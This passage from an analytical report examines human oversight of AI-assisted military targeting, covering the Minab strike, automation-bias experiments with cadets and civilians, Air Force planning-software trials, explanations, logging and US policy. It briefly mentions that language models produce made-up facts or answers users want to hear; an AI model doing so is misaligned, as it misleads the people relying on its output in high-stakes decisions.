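On 16 September, the day before the UN mission reported, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing in Washington on AI in targeting. According to the commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the purpose was to examine the technology's consequences for human rights. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses argued human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI.

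The military says that commanders always make the final decision. Manson does not dispute that, but she told GZERO Media that the work leading up to the decision now moves so fast that it is becoming harder to verify. She added that the military knows language models can produce made-up facts or answers that users want to hear, but that it does not yet have adequate remedies.

The public accounts of Minab do not contradict the military's statement, and nobody has reported that software launched the missiles without approval. But a commander who approved an attack on a Revolutionary Guard facility was relying on a file that described the site incorrectly because it was out of date, and the right to refuse was of little use without information that gave a reason to refuse.

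In an opinion article in Military Times, Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the U.S. Digital Service, calls it a design failure to give a person no task except approving a machine's actions. His example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s that frequently stopped with unexplained error messages. Operators got used to pressing a key to continue, sometimes hundreds of times a day, and one operator repeatedly restarted the machine without knowing it was overdosing a patient. Six patients suffered overdoses, and three of them died.

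The comparison with the Therac-25 fits an officer who clicks "accept" on one target after another better than it fits Minab. The Therac-25 had dangerous software faults, and no public finding shows that Maven malfunctioned before the school strike. The Therac-25 also produced so many warnings that its operators ignored them, while Central Command's staff waited for a warning and received none. Dickerson's remark that an illusion of oversight can be worse than none applies to both cases. If the staff had known that Maven did not check the age of its data, they would have had more reason to check the dates themselves.

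In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon personnel that the report on Minab would not be published until after the midterm elections of 3 November, according to The Straits Times. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. By late November it had still not said what caused the strike, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news item that relays reporting by The Atlantic. The Pentagon had also refused to let Senator Chris Murphy visit the base in Qatar that houses a Central Command headquarters.

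## Experiments on how military people use machine advice

Nobody outside the armed forces knows how often reviewers in Gaza or at Central Command approved a wrong recommendation, because the militaries have not published their error rates. Researchers can count such mistakes in an experiment, though the participants risk nothing. The researchers set a task with a known answer, give some wrong advice on purpose and record who follows it.

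Few of these experiments have used military people. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education.

### Ten aircraft and a second opinion

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's armed forces or to an enemy's. They checked the taper of the wing, the shape of the wing tip and the shape of the tail against a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft. The last five were harder because the picture completely hid one feature.

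After answering, participants usually received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey described the adviser as having undergone "extensive testing and training" for the conditions, or as still going through it. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants could then keep their first answer or change it. In some rounds they instead read that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

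Kahn and colleagues measured how often people switched to a wrong answer because the algorithm recommended it. They used only the easier rounds, when participants could check the advice against the picture.

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians | Trials included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | Apparently all easier rounds with advice from the algorithm |
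| Followed wrong advice, as a statistical model predicts | 8.3% | 18.2% | Only those in which the advice was wrong |
| Did not follow right advice | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) | Apparently all easier rounds with advice from the algorithm |

The first and second rows describe the same behaviour with different denominators. The algorithm was right in about half the trials, when nobody could have followed wrong advice, and including those trials roughly halves the percentage. The model uses only the 870 trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and opinions about it. Its 95 per cent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for civilians.

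The first measure would fall if the algorithm became more accurate, even if people were no more careful. The second measures how likely people are to follow wrong advice when they receive it, so it is better for comparing groups or thinking about other systems. By either measure, cadets made this error less than half as often as civilians.

### Right advice that people did not follow

The two groups seem equally reluctant to accept correct advice, which Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion. But their measure counts every failure to switch answers when the algorithm was right, apparently including trials in which the participant had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch. If about half of the cadets' 516 trials came with correct advice, the cadets "rejected" it in 229 of roughly 258, or nearly 90 per cent. Such a high rate of real rejection is hard to believe of people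 who had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly.

A better measure would use only trials in which the participant was wrong at first and the algorithm was right. The paper does not report this, but the practice scores allow a rough estimate. If participants were as accurate in the timed rounds as in practice, cadets accepted about half of the algorithm's corrections and civilians about a fifth, which would make the cadets less averse to the algorithm than the civilians. The estimate could be quite wrong, because the timed rounds were harder and the advice may not have been right exactly half the time.

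Kahn and colleagues report that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups, but they acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from participants' confidence in their own answers. The result probably depends heavily on how they counted, and an armed force shouldn't take it as evidence that its people trust machines too little.

### Why the cadets may have done better

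Kahn and colleagues think military education and training in AI may have helped the cadets, though they say they cannot prove it. Their best evidence is that cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was not. For civilians the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. So the cadets used relevant information that the civilians mostly ignored. The exact rates are uncertain, because the paper's text gives overall switching rates of 6.5 per cent for cadets and 11.6 per cent for civilians, while its summary tables give 14 and 23 per cent, and the paper does not explain the difference.

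The cadets were also better at the task. Civilians identified 52 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser, so some of the civilian decisions that the study counts as automation bias may have been sensible even though they turned out wrong. The difference between the groups remains when the model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only crudely.

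Cadets averaged 0.41 and civilians 0.25 on an index from 0 to 1 that combined knowledge of AI, exposure to it and experience with it. But neither this index nor trust in AI had a detectable effect in the model. The cadets' advantage may have come from some other part of their education, from greater effort or from the kind of person who volunteers. The course director invited 529 cadets, and fewer than half completed the survey, for a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of the marks in their course.

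The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025. In between, chatbots came into wide use, and many people saw for themselves that AI could be confidently wrong. Kahn and colleagues argue that the time gap doesn't matter much, because the aircraft task needs no technical knowledge and the average person still knows little about AI. That may be true of the task, but the argument is less convincing for people's willingness to doubt an algorithm. A new civilian sample from the same year as the cadets would show fairly cheaply whether the gap matters.

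Military training varies, and Patriot crews in 2003 had learned in drills to trust the system. The study therefore can't show that training in general protects people from automation bias. It also did not test experienced officers or enlisted operators.

The experiment's design probably made wrong advice easier to resist. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the algorithm's, whereas a reviewer in a targeting cell often starts from the machine's answer. They also saw only ten aircraft, with advice that was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People may therefore find it harder to doubt a system that has been right for months, an effect that a 12-minute survey could not reproduce.

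The study also did not test errors of omission, like the one Central Command's staff apparently made over Minab. The advice came without reasons, so the study does not show whether explanations help, which other experimenters have tested.

Participants also worked alone, without trusted colleagues like those on the Vincennes or superiors like those who pressed one Israeli unit for more targets. Kahn and colleagues note that if standing procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies in decisions by senior leaders rather than in the operator's bias. They suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory.

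### A little knowledge of AI

The civilians came from a larger experiment with the same task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to test whether people who know a little about AI rely on it more than those who know nothing or a lot. They based this idea on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand.

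The results followed that pattern. People with the least background in AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after the algorithm's advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent among those with more background, then fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion to algorithms in the first group, automation bias in the second and better judgement in the third.

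Their main measure doesn't quite support that description, because it counts all switching, whether someone corrects a mistake on good advice or abandons a right answer on bad advice. A more informative analysis covers people who had done poorly during practice, and looks at switches that either corrected a mistake or introduced one. Among people with little background in AI, about half of these switches were corrections, as one would expect if they followed good and bad advice equally readily. The share rose to nearly 70 per cent as background increased, so better-informed people do seem to have chosen more wisely when to follow the advice.

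The fall at the top of the curve is based on fewer people. Three quarters of the respondents scored below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1, and only 25 of some 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI fully correctly.

A short introductory course on AI could make military staff rely on machines more before it makes them better judges, but the experiment did not follow anyone through a course. It compared different people at one moment, and those with more background in AI may differ in other ways that affect their judgement. To find out what a course does, researchers would have to assign some staff to it at random and test everyone on the same advice afterwards.

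Participants who misidentified every practice aircraft changed their answers on the algorithm's advice more than 25 per cent of the time, against 18 per cent for those with perfect practice scores. The best scorers also paid more attention to how well tested the algorithm was. This suggests that teaching people to recognise aircraft may help them judge advice about aircraft, even without teaching them about AI. The finding also fits the concern in Israel's Unit 8200 that reviewers with weaker Arabic could not catch the software's mistranslations.

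### What senior officers say they would trust

Senior officers help decide which systems a force adopts and how much checking it requires. For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each read about a fictional large war in which the Army used a new AI-enabled technology. The survey randomly varied nine features of the technology and its use, such as its precision, the degree of human control and the number of civilians it killed. Officers rated nine such scenarios, so Lushenko could estimate how much each feature affected trust. He converted their answers to a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust).

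Civilian deaths had the largest effect on trust. At the highest level of deaths, the average rating was 0.47, just below the midpoint. Officers rated the most precise systems 0.70 and the least precise 0.59. They rated systems that shared control with a person 0.68 and fully autonomous ones 0.59. International regulation raised trust compared with no regulation, and American regulation raised it almost as much. Whether China or Russia also used the technology made no clear difference.

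Officers were particularly wary of fully autonomous strikes. One wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision". *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), an earlier article apparently about the same survey, says that service members question the merits of working with machines. The ratings look somewhat more positive than that, since most of the averages Lushenko reports are above the midpoint. The officers seem to have been willing to trust AI under certain conditions, which they stated fairly clearly.

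Lushenko measured what officers said, but people who say in a survey that they want human oversight may still approve a machine's recommendations quickly when they are busy. He notes that the survey didn't reproduce the anxiety or lack of sleep of a real crisis. The survey also described a technology used in a war, although the article is about strategic decisions. He argues that officers apply similar standards at every level, and suggests that anyone who disagrees could write scenarios about deterrence or ending a war.

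Lushenko's survey told officers how precise the system was and how many civilians it would kill, but commanders rarely know either with any confidence. Israeli officers apparently had only one early check of Lavender's accuracy to go on. Officers can base their trust on precision and civilian harm, as those in the survey did, only if somebody keeps measuring both.

### Software that proposes battle plans

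In 2025 the US Air Force held three trials of software that proposes courses of action, which are plans for using particular aircraft and weapons to reach a commander's goal. It called the series the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The Air Force claimed that in the first trial AI made planning seven times faster, with no more mistakes than people.

The second took place in Las Vegas in August. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds, or roughly 400 times as many plans per minute. But Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, said the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The software made subtle mistakes, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the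 weather. Claude expected people to keep checking the plans for the foreseeable future.

The U.S. Air Force's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more positive and reports that the software was about as accurate as people. It also reports that, in one case, a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent. The companies had only two weeks to build their tools, so the errors in this trial are a poor guide to how a finished product would perform.

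Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or around 300 per problem. If 70 per cent were valid, 90 of the 300 would be faulty. Checking all 300 at one minute each would take five hours, and a subtle error may take longer than a minute to find. Staff would have to let software discard most of the solutions, so they would need to know how it chose which to show them.

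*Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force article by Henley, reports that in the third trial, in September, people typically took around 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48 per cent of which were "viable and tactically valid". The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best system's plans met the same standard. Seven teams had brought tools, so this compares the best of several systems with typical human performance. The article gives no average for the machines.

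It also does not define "viable and tactically valid", name the judges or give the number of plans they assessed. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the programme, said the systems considered risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces. A plan could satisfy all of those and still be poor, for instance because an experienced enemy would expect it. The 97 per cent figure would be impressive if experienced planners judged the plans without knowing who had made them, but the software had a large advantage if the judges mainly checked constraints that the programmers had already built in.

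The 48 per cent for people probably comes from first drafts of plans, which staff normally correct before anyone flies them, or from unfamiliar problems. An air force whose finished plans failed half the time would have trouble operating.

Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts the third trial, in which Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, with the subtle errors in earlier tests. Hallucinations are false or irrelevant outputs from an AI system, so a plan may contain none and still pick the wrong sensor for cloudy weather. The simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers announced effects such as closed airfields by hand. The third trial may therefore have been a weak test of the kind of mistake Claude had described.

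The published figures also compare people working alone with software working alone, although the trials were meant to study the two together. A participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, told Henley that some of the software's plans were "about 80% solutions" and gave her team a good starting point. To find out how useful such plans are, the Air Force would have to judge the plans that people finished with the software's help, and record how long those people took and which faults they missed. It could do this in another series of trials it planned for 2026.

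### When a reviewer adds errors

Adding a person to check a machine can increase the total number of mistakes. Suppose that a machine labels each aircraft as friend or enemy and a person accepts or rejects the label. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *a* the share of its wrong answers that the person accepts, and *r* the share of its right answers that the person rejects. With only two possible answers, rejecting a right one always produces an error and rejecting a wrong one always corrects it. The share of final decisions that are wrong is therefore

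*e* × *a* + (1 − *e*) × *r*

The first term, the same product as in the Patriot case, covers machine errors that the person lets through, and the second covers errors that the person adds.

Suppose a machine is wrong 5 per cent of the time. Its reviewer accepts 8 per cent of its wrong answers, close to the cadets' rate in the model, and rejects 10 per cent of its right answers, an invented figure. In 1,000 cases the machine makes 50 errors. The reviewer accepts 4 of them but also rejects 95 of the 950 right answers. The result is 99 errors, compared with 50 for the machine alone.

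A person who ignored the machine and was right 90 per cent of the time would make 100 errors. The reviewer in the example gains almost nothing from the machine, despite scoring very well on a test of automation bias. A second reviewer, who accepts 60 per cent of wrong answers but rejects only 1 per cent of right ones, would score terribly on that test but leave about 40 errors, fewer than the machine alone.

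Review reduces the total only if *r* is less than *e* × (1 − *a*) / (1 − *e*). With *e* at 5 per cent and *a* at 8 per cent, the limit is about 4.8 per cent. If the machine is wrong 20 per cent of the time and *a* is unchanged, the limit rises to 23 per cent. These figures illustrate Bainbridge's objection, since the better the machine becomes, the more certain a reviewer needs to be before overruling it.

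The figure of 8 per cent is too low, because the West Point study counted only people who switched to a wrong answer. A reviewer can also make the same mistake as the machine independently and see no reason to object. The machine is seldom wrong, so raising *a* to 30 per cent to allow for this would increase the total only slightly, to 110, and most of the errors would still come from rejecting right answers.

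Some errors are worse than others, but a simple count treats them all the same. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 aircraft are friendly and 100 are hostile, the machine mislabels 5 per cent of each group, and the force attacks every aircraft whose final label is "hostile". The reviewer is the same as in the first example.

| Who checks the labels | Friendly aircraft attacked | Enemy aircraft missed | All errors |
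|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 45.0 | 5.0 | 50.0 |
| A person checks every label | 89.1 | 9.9 | 99.0 |
| A person checks only "enemy" labels | 3.6 | 14.5 | 18.1 |

A reviewer who checks every label does great harm by overruling correct "friendly" labels, because there are so many of them. If the same reviewer checks only the "enemy" labels, friendly aircraft are far safer than with no review. The reviewer's skill is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the rule about what to check. Most approval rules are closer to the second case, since a crew needs permission to fire but not to hold fire.

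The narrower check spares about 41 friendly aircraft but lets nearly ten more enemies through. A force should accept that trade unless it considers missing an enemy more than about four times as bad as attacking a friend. A commander watching a quiet border with airliners passing is very unlikely to think so, but one whose battery expects missiles with chemical warheads might.

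## Explaining a machine-assisted decision and answering for it

A reviewer needs more information than the label on the screen provides to accept fewer of the machine's wrong answers and also reject fewer of its right ones. Investigators need much of the same information to establish why a strike hit the wrong people and who should answer for it.

### What people cannot see

A system may make some things clear to its users but not others. They may not know the reason for an output or the system's current mode, meaning what it will do by itself and which console controls it. The screen may not show where the underlying data came from or how old they are. The organisation may also have no record of who approved a decision and why.

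| What people cannot see | Who needs it | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Current mode | Operators, within seconds; commanders, before they give an order | An order to make Patriot launchers ready also made one fire |
| Reason for an output | Operators who must accept or reject it; investigators looking for a fault that could recur | Officers approved Lavender's names without finding out why it had marked them |
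| Origin and age of the data | Analysts who prepare a target; the commander who approves it | The file on the school in Minab still described a base |
| Record of approval | Investigators and courts; commanders who want to know how carefully their staff check | The Vincennes tapes lacked the captain's console actions |

A remedy for one of these gaps may do nothing for the others. If the reused track number misled anyone on the Vincennes, the altitude they saw was accurate but belonged to another aircraft, and an explanation of how the radar measures altitude would not have helped. An engineer trying to prevent a repeat of an error needs to know which pixels led software to mark a vehicle. A court seldom needs that detail, but it does need to establish what the people involved could see and whether they took reasonable care.

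### Confidence scores

A confidence score is the software's estimate of the chance that its output is right. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the software is right, so that about 80 per cent of the outputs scored at 80 per cent are correct. Calibrated scores can still be useless to a reviewer deciding which outputs to doubt. For example, software that is right nine times in ten and scores every output at 90 per cent is perfectly calibrated.

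Suppose that software labels 1,000 vehicles, 800 of them with 95 per cent confidence and 200 with 70 per cent. If the scores are calibrated, 40 labels in the first group are wrong and 60 in the second. A reviewer with time for 200 checks would come across 60 errors by checking the low-scoring labels, and about 20 by choosing at random. Suppose the unit then moves to a region where the vehicles look different, and the software still scores 800 labels at 95 per cent but gets only about 80 per cent of them right. The first group now contains about 160 errors, and a reviewer who checks only the low-scoring labels will miss them all.

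Somebody has to keep comparing scores with outcomes to notice such a change. A weather service can do this daily because it finds out whether it rained, but a military may never learn who was inside a building it bombed.

Even good information about a machine's reliability may not change what people do. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. In one, 160 undergraduates managed simulated uncrewed vehicles with help from an automated adviser. Some received feedback meant to match their trust to the adviser's reliability, but it did not help them.

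### Do explanations reduce automation bias?

People may still follow bad advice from software that gives its reasons, although many engineers have hoped that explanations would prevent this. One common method highlights the features that most influenced an output, for instance by colouring part of an image. In an experiment that Romeo and Conti describe, 92 radiologists examined mammograms with these coloured maps. The maps improved accuracy only when the AI's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the radiologists tended to diagnose disease that was not there, probably because they concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest.

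Experience protects people only partly. In another study in the review, 27 radiologists received wrong suggestions about mammograms. Accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among the inexperienced, and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced.

According to the review, explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate or reducing automation bias. Complicated explanations added to mental workload, while very simple ones were especially misleading when the AI was wrong. In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues tested explanations in a game and a simulation of a radiologist's work. People who saw explanations were no better at resisting wrong advice, and sometimes worse, but they finished sooner and often gave more accurate answers. These results are compatible because, if the machine is usually right,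 an explanation that makes people agree with it more often will raise their average score and also make them more likely to accept its rare mistakes.

The evidence is thinner than the total of 19,774 participants suggests. Nearly half of them took part in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment, which did not test explanations, and 11 of the 35 studies concern health care. Three of the studies found no general tendency to follow machines, but their participants mostly accepted advice that fitted what they already believed. That would still be a problem for an armed force, because staff who expect to find an enemy base in a certain place will readily accept a machine's explanation that places it there.

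### Explanations that make checking cheaper

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that the results vary because an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Knowing how the software reached its answer usually doesn't let them do that.

In the main example, software states whether there is a way through a maze, and a person has to accept or reject the statement. Without an explanation, the person must either trust the software or solve the maze. If the software also draws its route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Checking a route is much faster than finding one, as with certain hard problems in computer science. If the route does cross a wall, however, the person learns only that this route fails, and another may exist.

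Fok and Weld list 29 experimental tasks from earlier papers. They judged that the explanation let people verify the answer in five of them, and in all five, people and software together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other tasks, the combination did not do better. In the remaining three it did, but it did just as well when people saw only the recommendation and a confidence score. The match between theory and results looks almost too good, since Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, presumably knowing how the studies had come out. The distinction isn't always obvious, either. In two of the studies, people answered multiple-choice questions about long texts with the help of written arguments, yet Fok and Weld classified one as allowing verification and the other as not.

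*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) directly tested whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes. It reports five studies with 731 people, using mazes and a simulated AI that named an exit. In the first study, participants solved mazes of three sizes, and half of them also saw the AI's proposed path, which ran through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. With easy and medium mazes, seeing the path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong answer. With the hardest mazes, 50 squares by 50, those who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers. The path saved little effort on an easy maze because solving the maze was almost as easy as checking the path.

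The second study kept the content of the explanation but changed its form. Some participants read the path as a list of steps beside the maze ("left, left, up" and so on). They accepted wrong answers more often than those who saw a coloured line, and about as often as those with no explanation. The list contained everything needed to catch the error, but following it took too much work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar result from a larger annotation experiment with 2,784 participants, in which people corrected the AI's mistakes less often when a correction required extra effort.

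Vasconcelos and colleagues describe this as a choice about costs and benefits. In its simplest form, checking is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *L* is what an uncaught error costs the reviewer and *c* is the cost of checking. If advice is wrong 5 per cent of the time and an error costs the reviewer the equivalent of an hour's trouble, a check is worth up to three minutes. If the machine improves and is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, a check is worth 36 seconds. In targeting, most of the cost falls on people near the target. A reviewer who will never hear about a mistake, and whose superiors count targets per hour, has little personal reason to spend even the 36 seconds.

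An organisation can change each of these quantities. Vasconcelos and colleagues found in their fourth study that people relied less on wrong answers when they earned more for being right. Telling people they are responsible may have less effect. Romeo and Conti cite an experiment in which 93 people chose job candidates with AI advice. Warning them that the AI could err made them check more, while stressing their responsibility had no significant effect. One small study isn't conclusive, but the difference makes sense because, unlike a payment, a reminder may not change what the reviewer stands to gain.

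Designers can also make people decide before they see the machine's answer, as the West Point cadets did. In their review, Romeo and Conti report that this and similar measures reduced reliance on wrong advice, though participants liked them less than ordinary explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that people in the same experiment also relied less on correct advice, which the review does not mention. An independent first answer is probably worth the time for a unit with half an hour per target, but a Patriot crew with one minute has little time for it.

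By this standard, a useful display for the aircraft task would show the wing in the picture beside the wing in the guide. Nobody can check a score for membership of an armed group that quickly, whatever the software highlights. If the software lists a shared chat group and a new phone, the reviewer learns why the score is high but not whether the man is a fighter. Reviews of 20 seconds, like those one officer described in Gaza, would have been too short to establish that, even with a much better explanation.

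### Showing where the data came from

A quotation from the source is one kind of explanation that people can check. Fok and Weld give the example of software that answers a factual question and shows the sentence it relied on, from a publication the reader trusts. The reader can then compare the answer with the sentence. A targeting system could similarly show the latest photograph of a building, the date it was taken and the last person to confirm what the building was for.

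The method depends on the source being right. The Minab file would have looked official because it came from the military's main intelligence database. Reviewers would have learned more from a date than from the database's name. Sources can also appear to confirm each other when they were all copied from the same older report, so a list of three entries may contain only one observation.

Staff can't consult records they don't know exist, like the analyst's 2019 note about the changes in Minab. In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, ordered its branches to keep catalogues of their data at every level of classification. The strategy cites a May 2021 memo that had already required this, so the department evidently thought the earlier order had not been enough. A catalogue would have helped somebody searching for information about the site,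 but it would not have corrected the main database unless someone had the job of comparing the two.

### Logs, and a system without them

To reconstruct a targeting decision, investigators need a log of who approved it, the data on the screen at that moment, the software version, the threshold in force, the sources the reviewer opened and the time spent on them. Developers may update a program every few months, as Maven's did, and an investigator who runs last year's case on this year's version could get a different answer. The organisation therefore also has to keep old versions.

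People can also fill in logs without thinking, a weakness Bainbridge saw in handwritten ones. After a few weeks, many will paste the same sentence into a box marked "reasons" each time. Records of behaviour, such as which sources a reviewer opened, are harder to fake by habit, but they can't show that the reviewer understood the material.

In September 2025 the US Army found that the prototype of its Next Generation Command and Control system (NGC2) lacked basic security controls. NGC2 is meant to bring the data and software that commanders use onto a shared platform. The defence company Anduril had received $100 million to build the prototype, with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms as partners. According to Mike Stone's report for Reuters, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official who authorises such systems, warned in an internal memo that the Army could not control who saw what,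 could not "see what users are doing" and could not verify that the software was secure. Chiulli wanted the Army to treat the prototype as "very high risk" because an enemy could probably gain lasting access without anyone noticing.

The memo was about security, but it also matters for accountability. Without a record of users' actions, nobody could show who had opened a target file or changed its coordinates. An intruder's change might look like a clerk's mistake, and clerks could avoid responsibility for their own mistakes by blaming an intruder.

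Anduril replied that the memo described "an outdated snapshot" and that normal development had already dealt with the concerns, BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. That is consistent with Chiulli's concerns, which also covered other companies' applications on the prototype. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said that most problems had taken days or weeks to fix and that one application still needed work, according to Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, an automated news summary.

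If Garciga was right about the repairs, the episode is partly a success, because the Army's own reviewer found the faults while the system was still a prototype. But the only public evidence of the repairs comes from statements by the Army and the companies. In June 2026, the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) announced that NGC2 was moving from prototype to delivery, with Anduril leading work on the shared data and Palantir still a partner. The move followed exercises with two divisions. Exercises can show whether soldiers are able to use the system, but a second security assessment would be needed to show whether commanders can now find out what soldiers did with it.

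### When following a machine is negligent

Blame depends heavily on what a person could have found out. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, an ethics article, distinguishes two ways of following a machine against the evidence. In the weak form, operators don't consult readily available contrary evidence, which the article links to negligence. In the strong form, they know about the evidence and follow the machine anyway.

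The condition that the evidence must be readily available matters most here. At Minab, the reviewers could easily have looked at a public map, but not at the analyst's note. An inquiry would therefore have to ask, for each piece of evidence, whether it was readily available and whether orders left time to look at it. An organisation that gives staff 30 seconds per target has in effect made most evidence unavailable to them. It is then hard to call the operator negligent for missing it, and the negligence would more plausibly lie with whoever set the pace.

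### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. The January 2023 version requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It also requires testing, and people who authorise or operate the weapons must act with appropriate care. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

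The rule on judgement concerns only the design of the weapon, so a commander could use a system that allows careful review, order everyone to skip the review, and still comply with the rule. The directive also does not apply to systems that are not weapons, so it appears not to cover software that only recommends targets, such as Maven.

That version may no longer be in force. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted in a U.S. Senate press release. The deadline fell on 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new text. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth to ask how he would protect American troops and allies if the revision shortened testing or limited human judgement. Tan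 (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points to a more basic difficulty, the lack of an agreed definition of "autonomous weapons".

The Pentagon had already changed its targeting doctrine in April, without announcing it. The new text describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Today a person initiates them, so the change would move humans from in the loop to on the loop, in this report's terms. The doctrine acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". The official's statement and the doctrine can both be true, because the official was describing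 current practice rather than future systems, and because the Pentagon decides which decisions are critical. The latest public edition of the doctrine dates from 2018, so outsiders can't check an officer's conduct against the current rules.

Congress has tried to turn some of this policy into law. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would bar the military from letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, and from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also ban using AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States, and make some of the directive's testing rules law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported in June that the bill had not yet reached the Senate floor and did not specify what the human judgement would involve.

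The bill's rule on planning would cover more than the directive because it includes software that isn't part of a weapon. But a court would struggle to apply it to a case like Minab, where several people reviewed the target and none of them checked what the building was. A rule that named the evidence required would be easier to apply. It could, for example, require a dated image from the past month for every fixed target near homes. Commanders would object, with some justification, that such rules are too rigid for war, so the law could let them waive the requirement in writing, which would at least record who made that decision.

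### A supplier's limits

Companies can set their own limits on how militaries use their products, and the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, raised the question of how far those limits may go. A supplier has some claim to a say because it may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable. The Pentagon also has a case, since elected governments are supposed to make the rules of war and voters cannot remove a company's managers.

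Contractual limits are hard to enforce because a supplier that can't see classified operations won't know whether its customer has kept to the terms, unless the contract gives it access to logs. A limit on autonomous weapons also would not have covered the strike on Minab, because people approved it. The failure there was in the information they relied on, and Palantir disclaimed responsibility for the data. A contract that specifies who must check the age of the data would do more to prevent another such strike than a promise to keep a person in the loop.

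### Control at design time

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, questions the emphasis on final approval. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he argues that last-minute human checks are least reliable when the stakes are highest, because people are rushed, tired and short of information. He thinks people should exercise control mainly when they design the system.

In Santoro's example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers who see one have to judge it from its movements, its timing and what is normal in the area. He argues that programmers can build such cues into a model if they are regular enough to guide a person. He sees no reason to expect one exhausted soldier to do better in a situation that is too new for a model with extensive data.

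Whoever decides will sometimes attack harmless people and sometimes miss a real threat. Santoro thinks that senior officials should set the balance in advance, because individual operators will not strike it consistently. The mathematics supports him on this point. If *H* is the harm done by attacking an innocent van and *M* the harm done by letting a dangerous one go, an attack does less expected harm than holding fire only when the chance that the van is dangerous exceeds

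*H* / (*H* + *M*)

If officials consider *H* four times as bad as *M*, the threshold is 80 per cent. That weighting is a value judgement, and it would be odd for it to depend on how tired an operator is.

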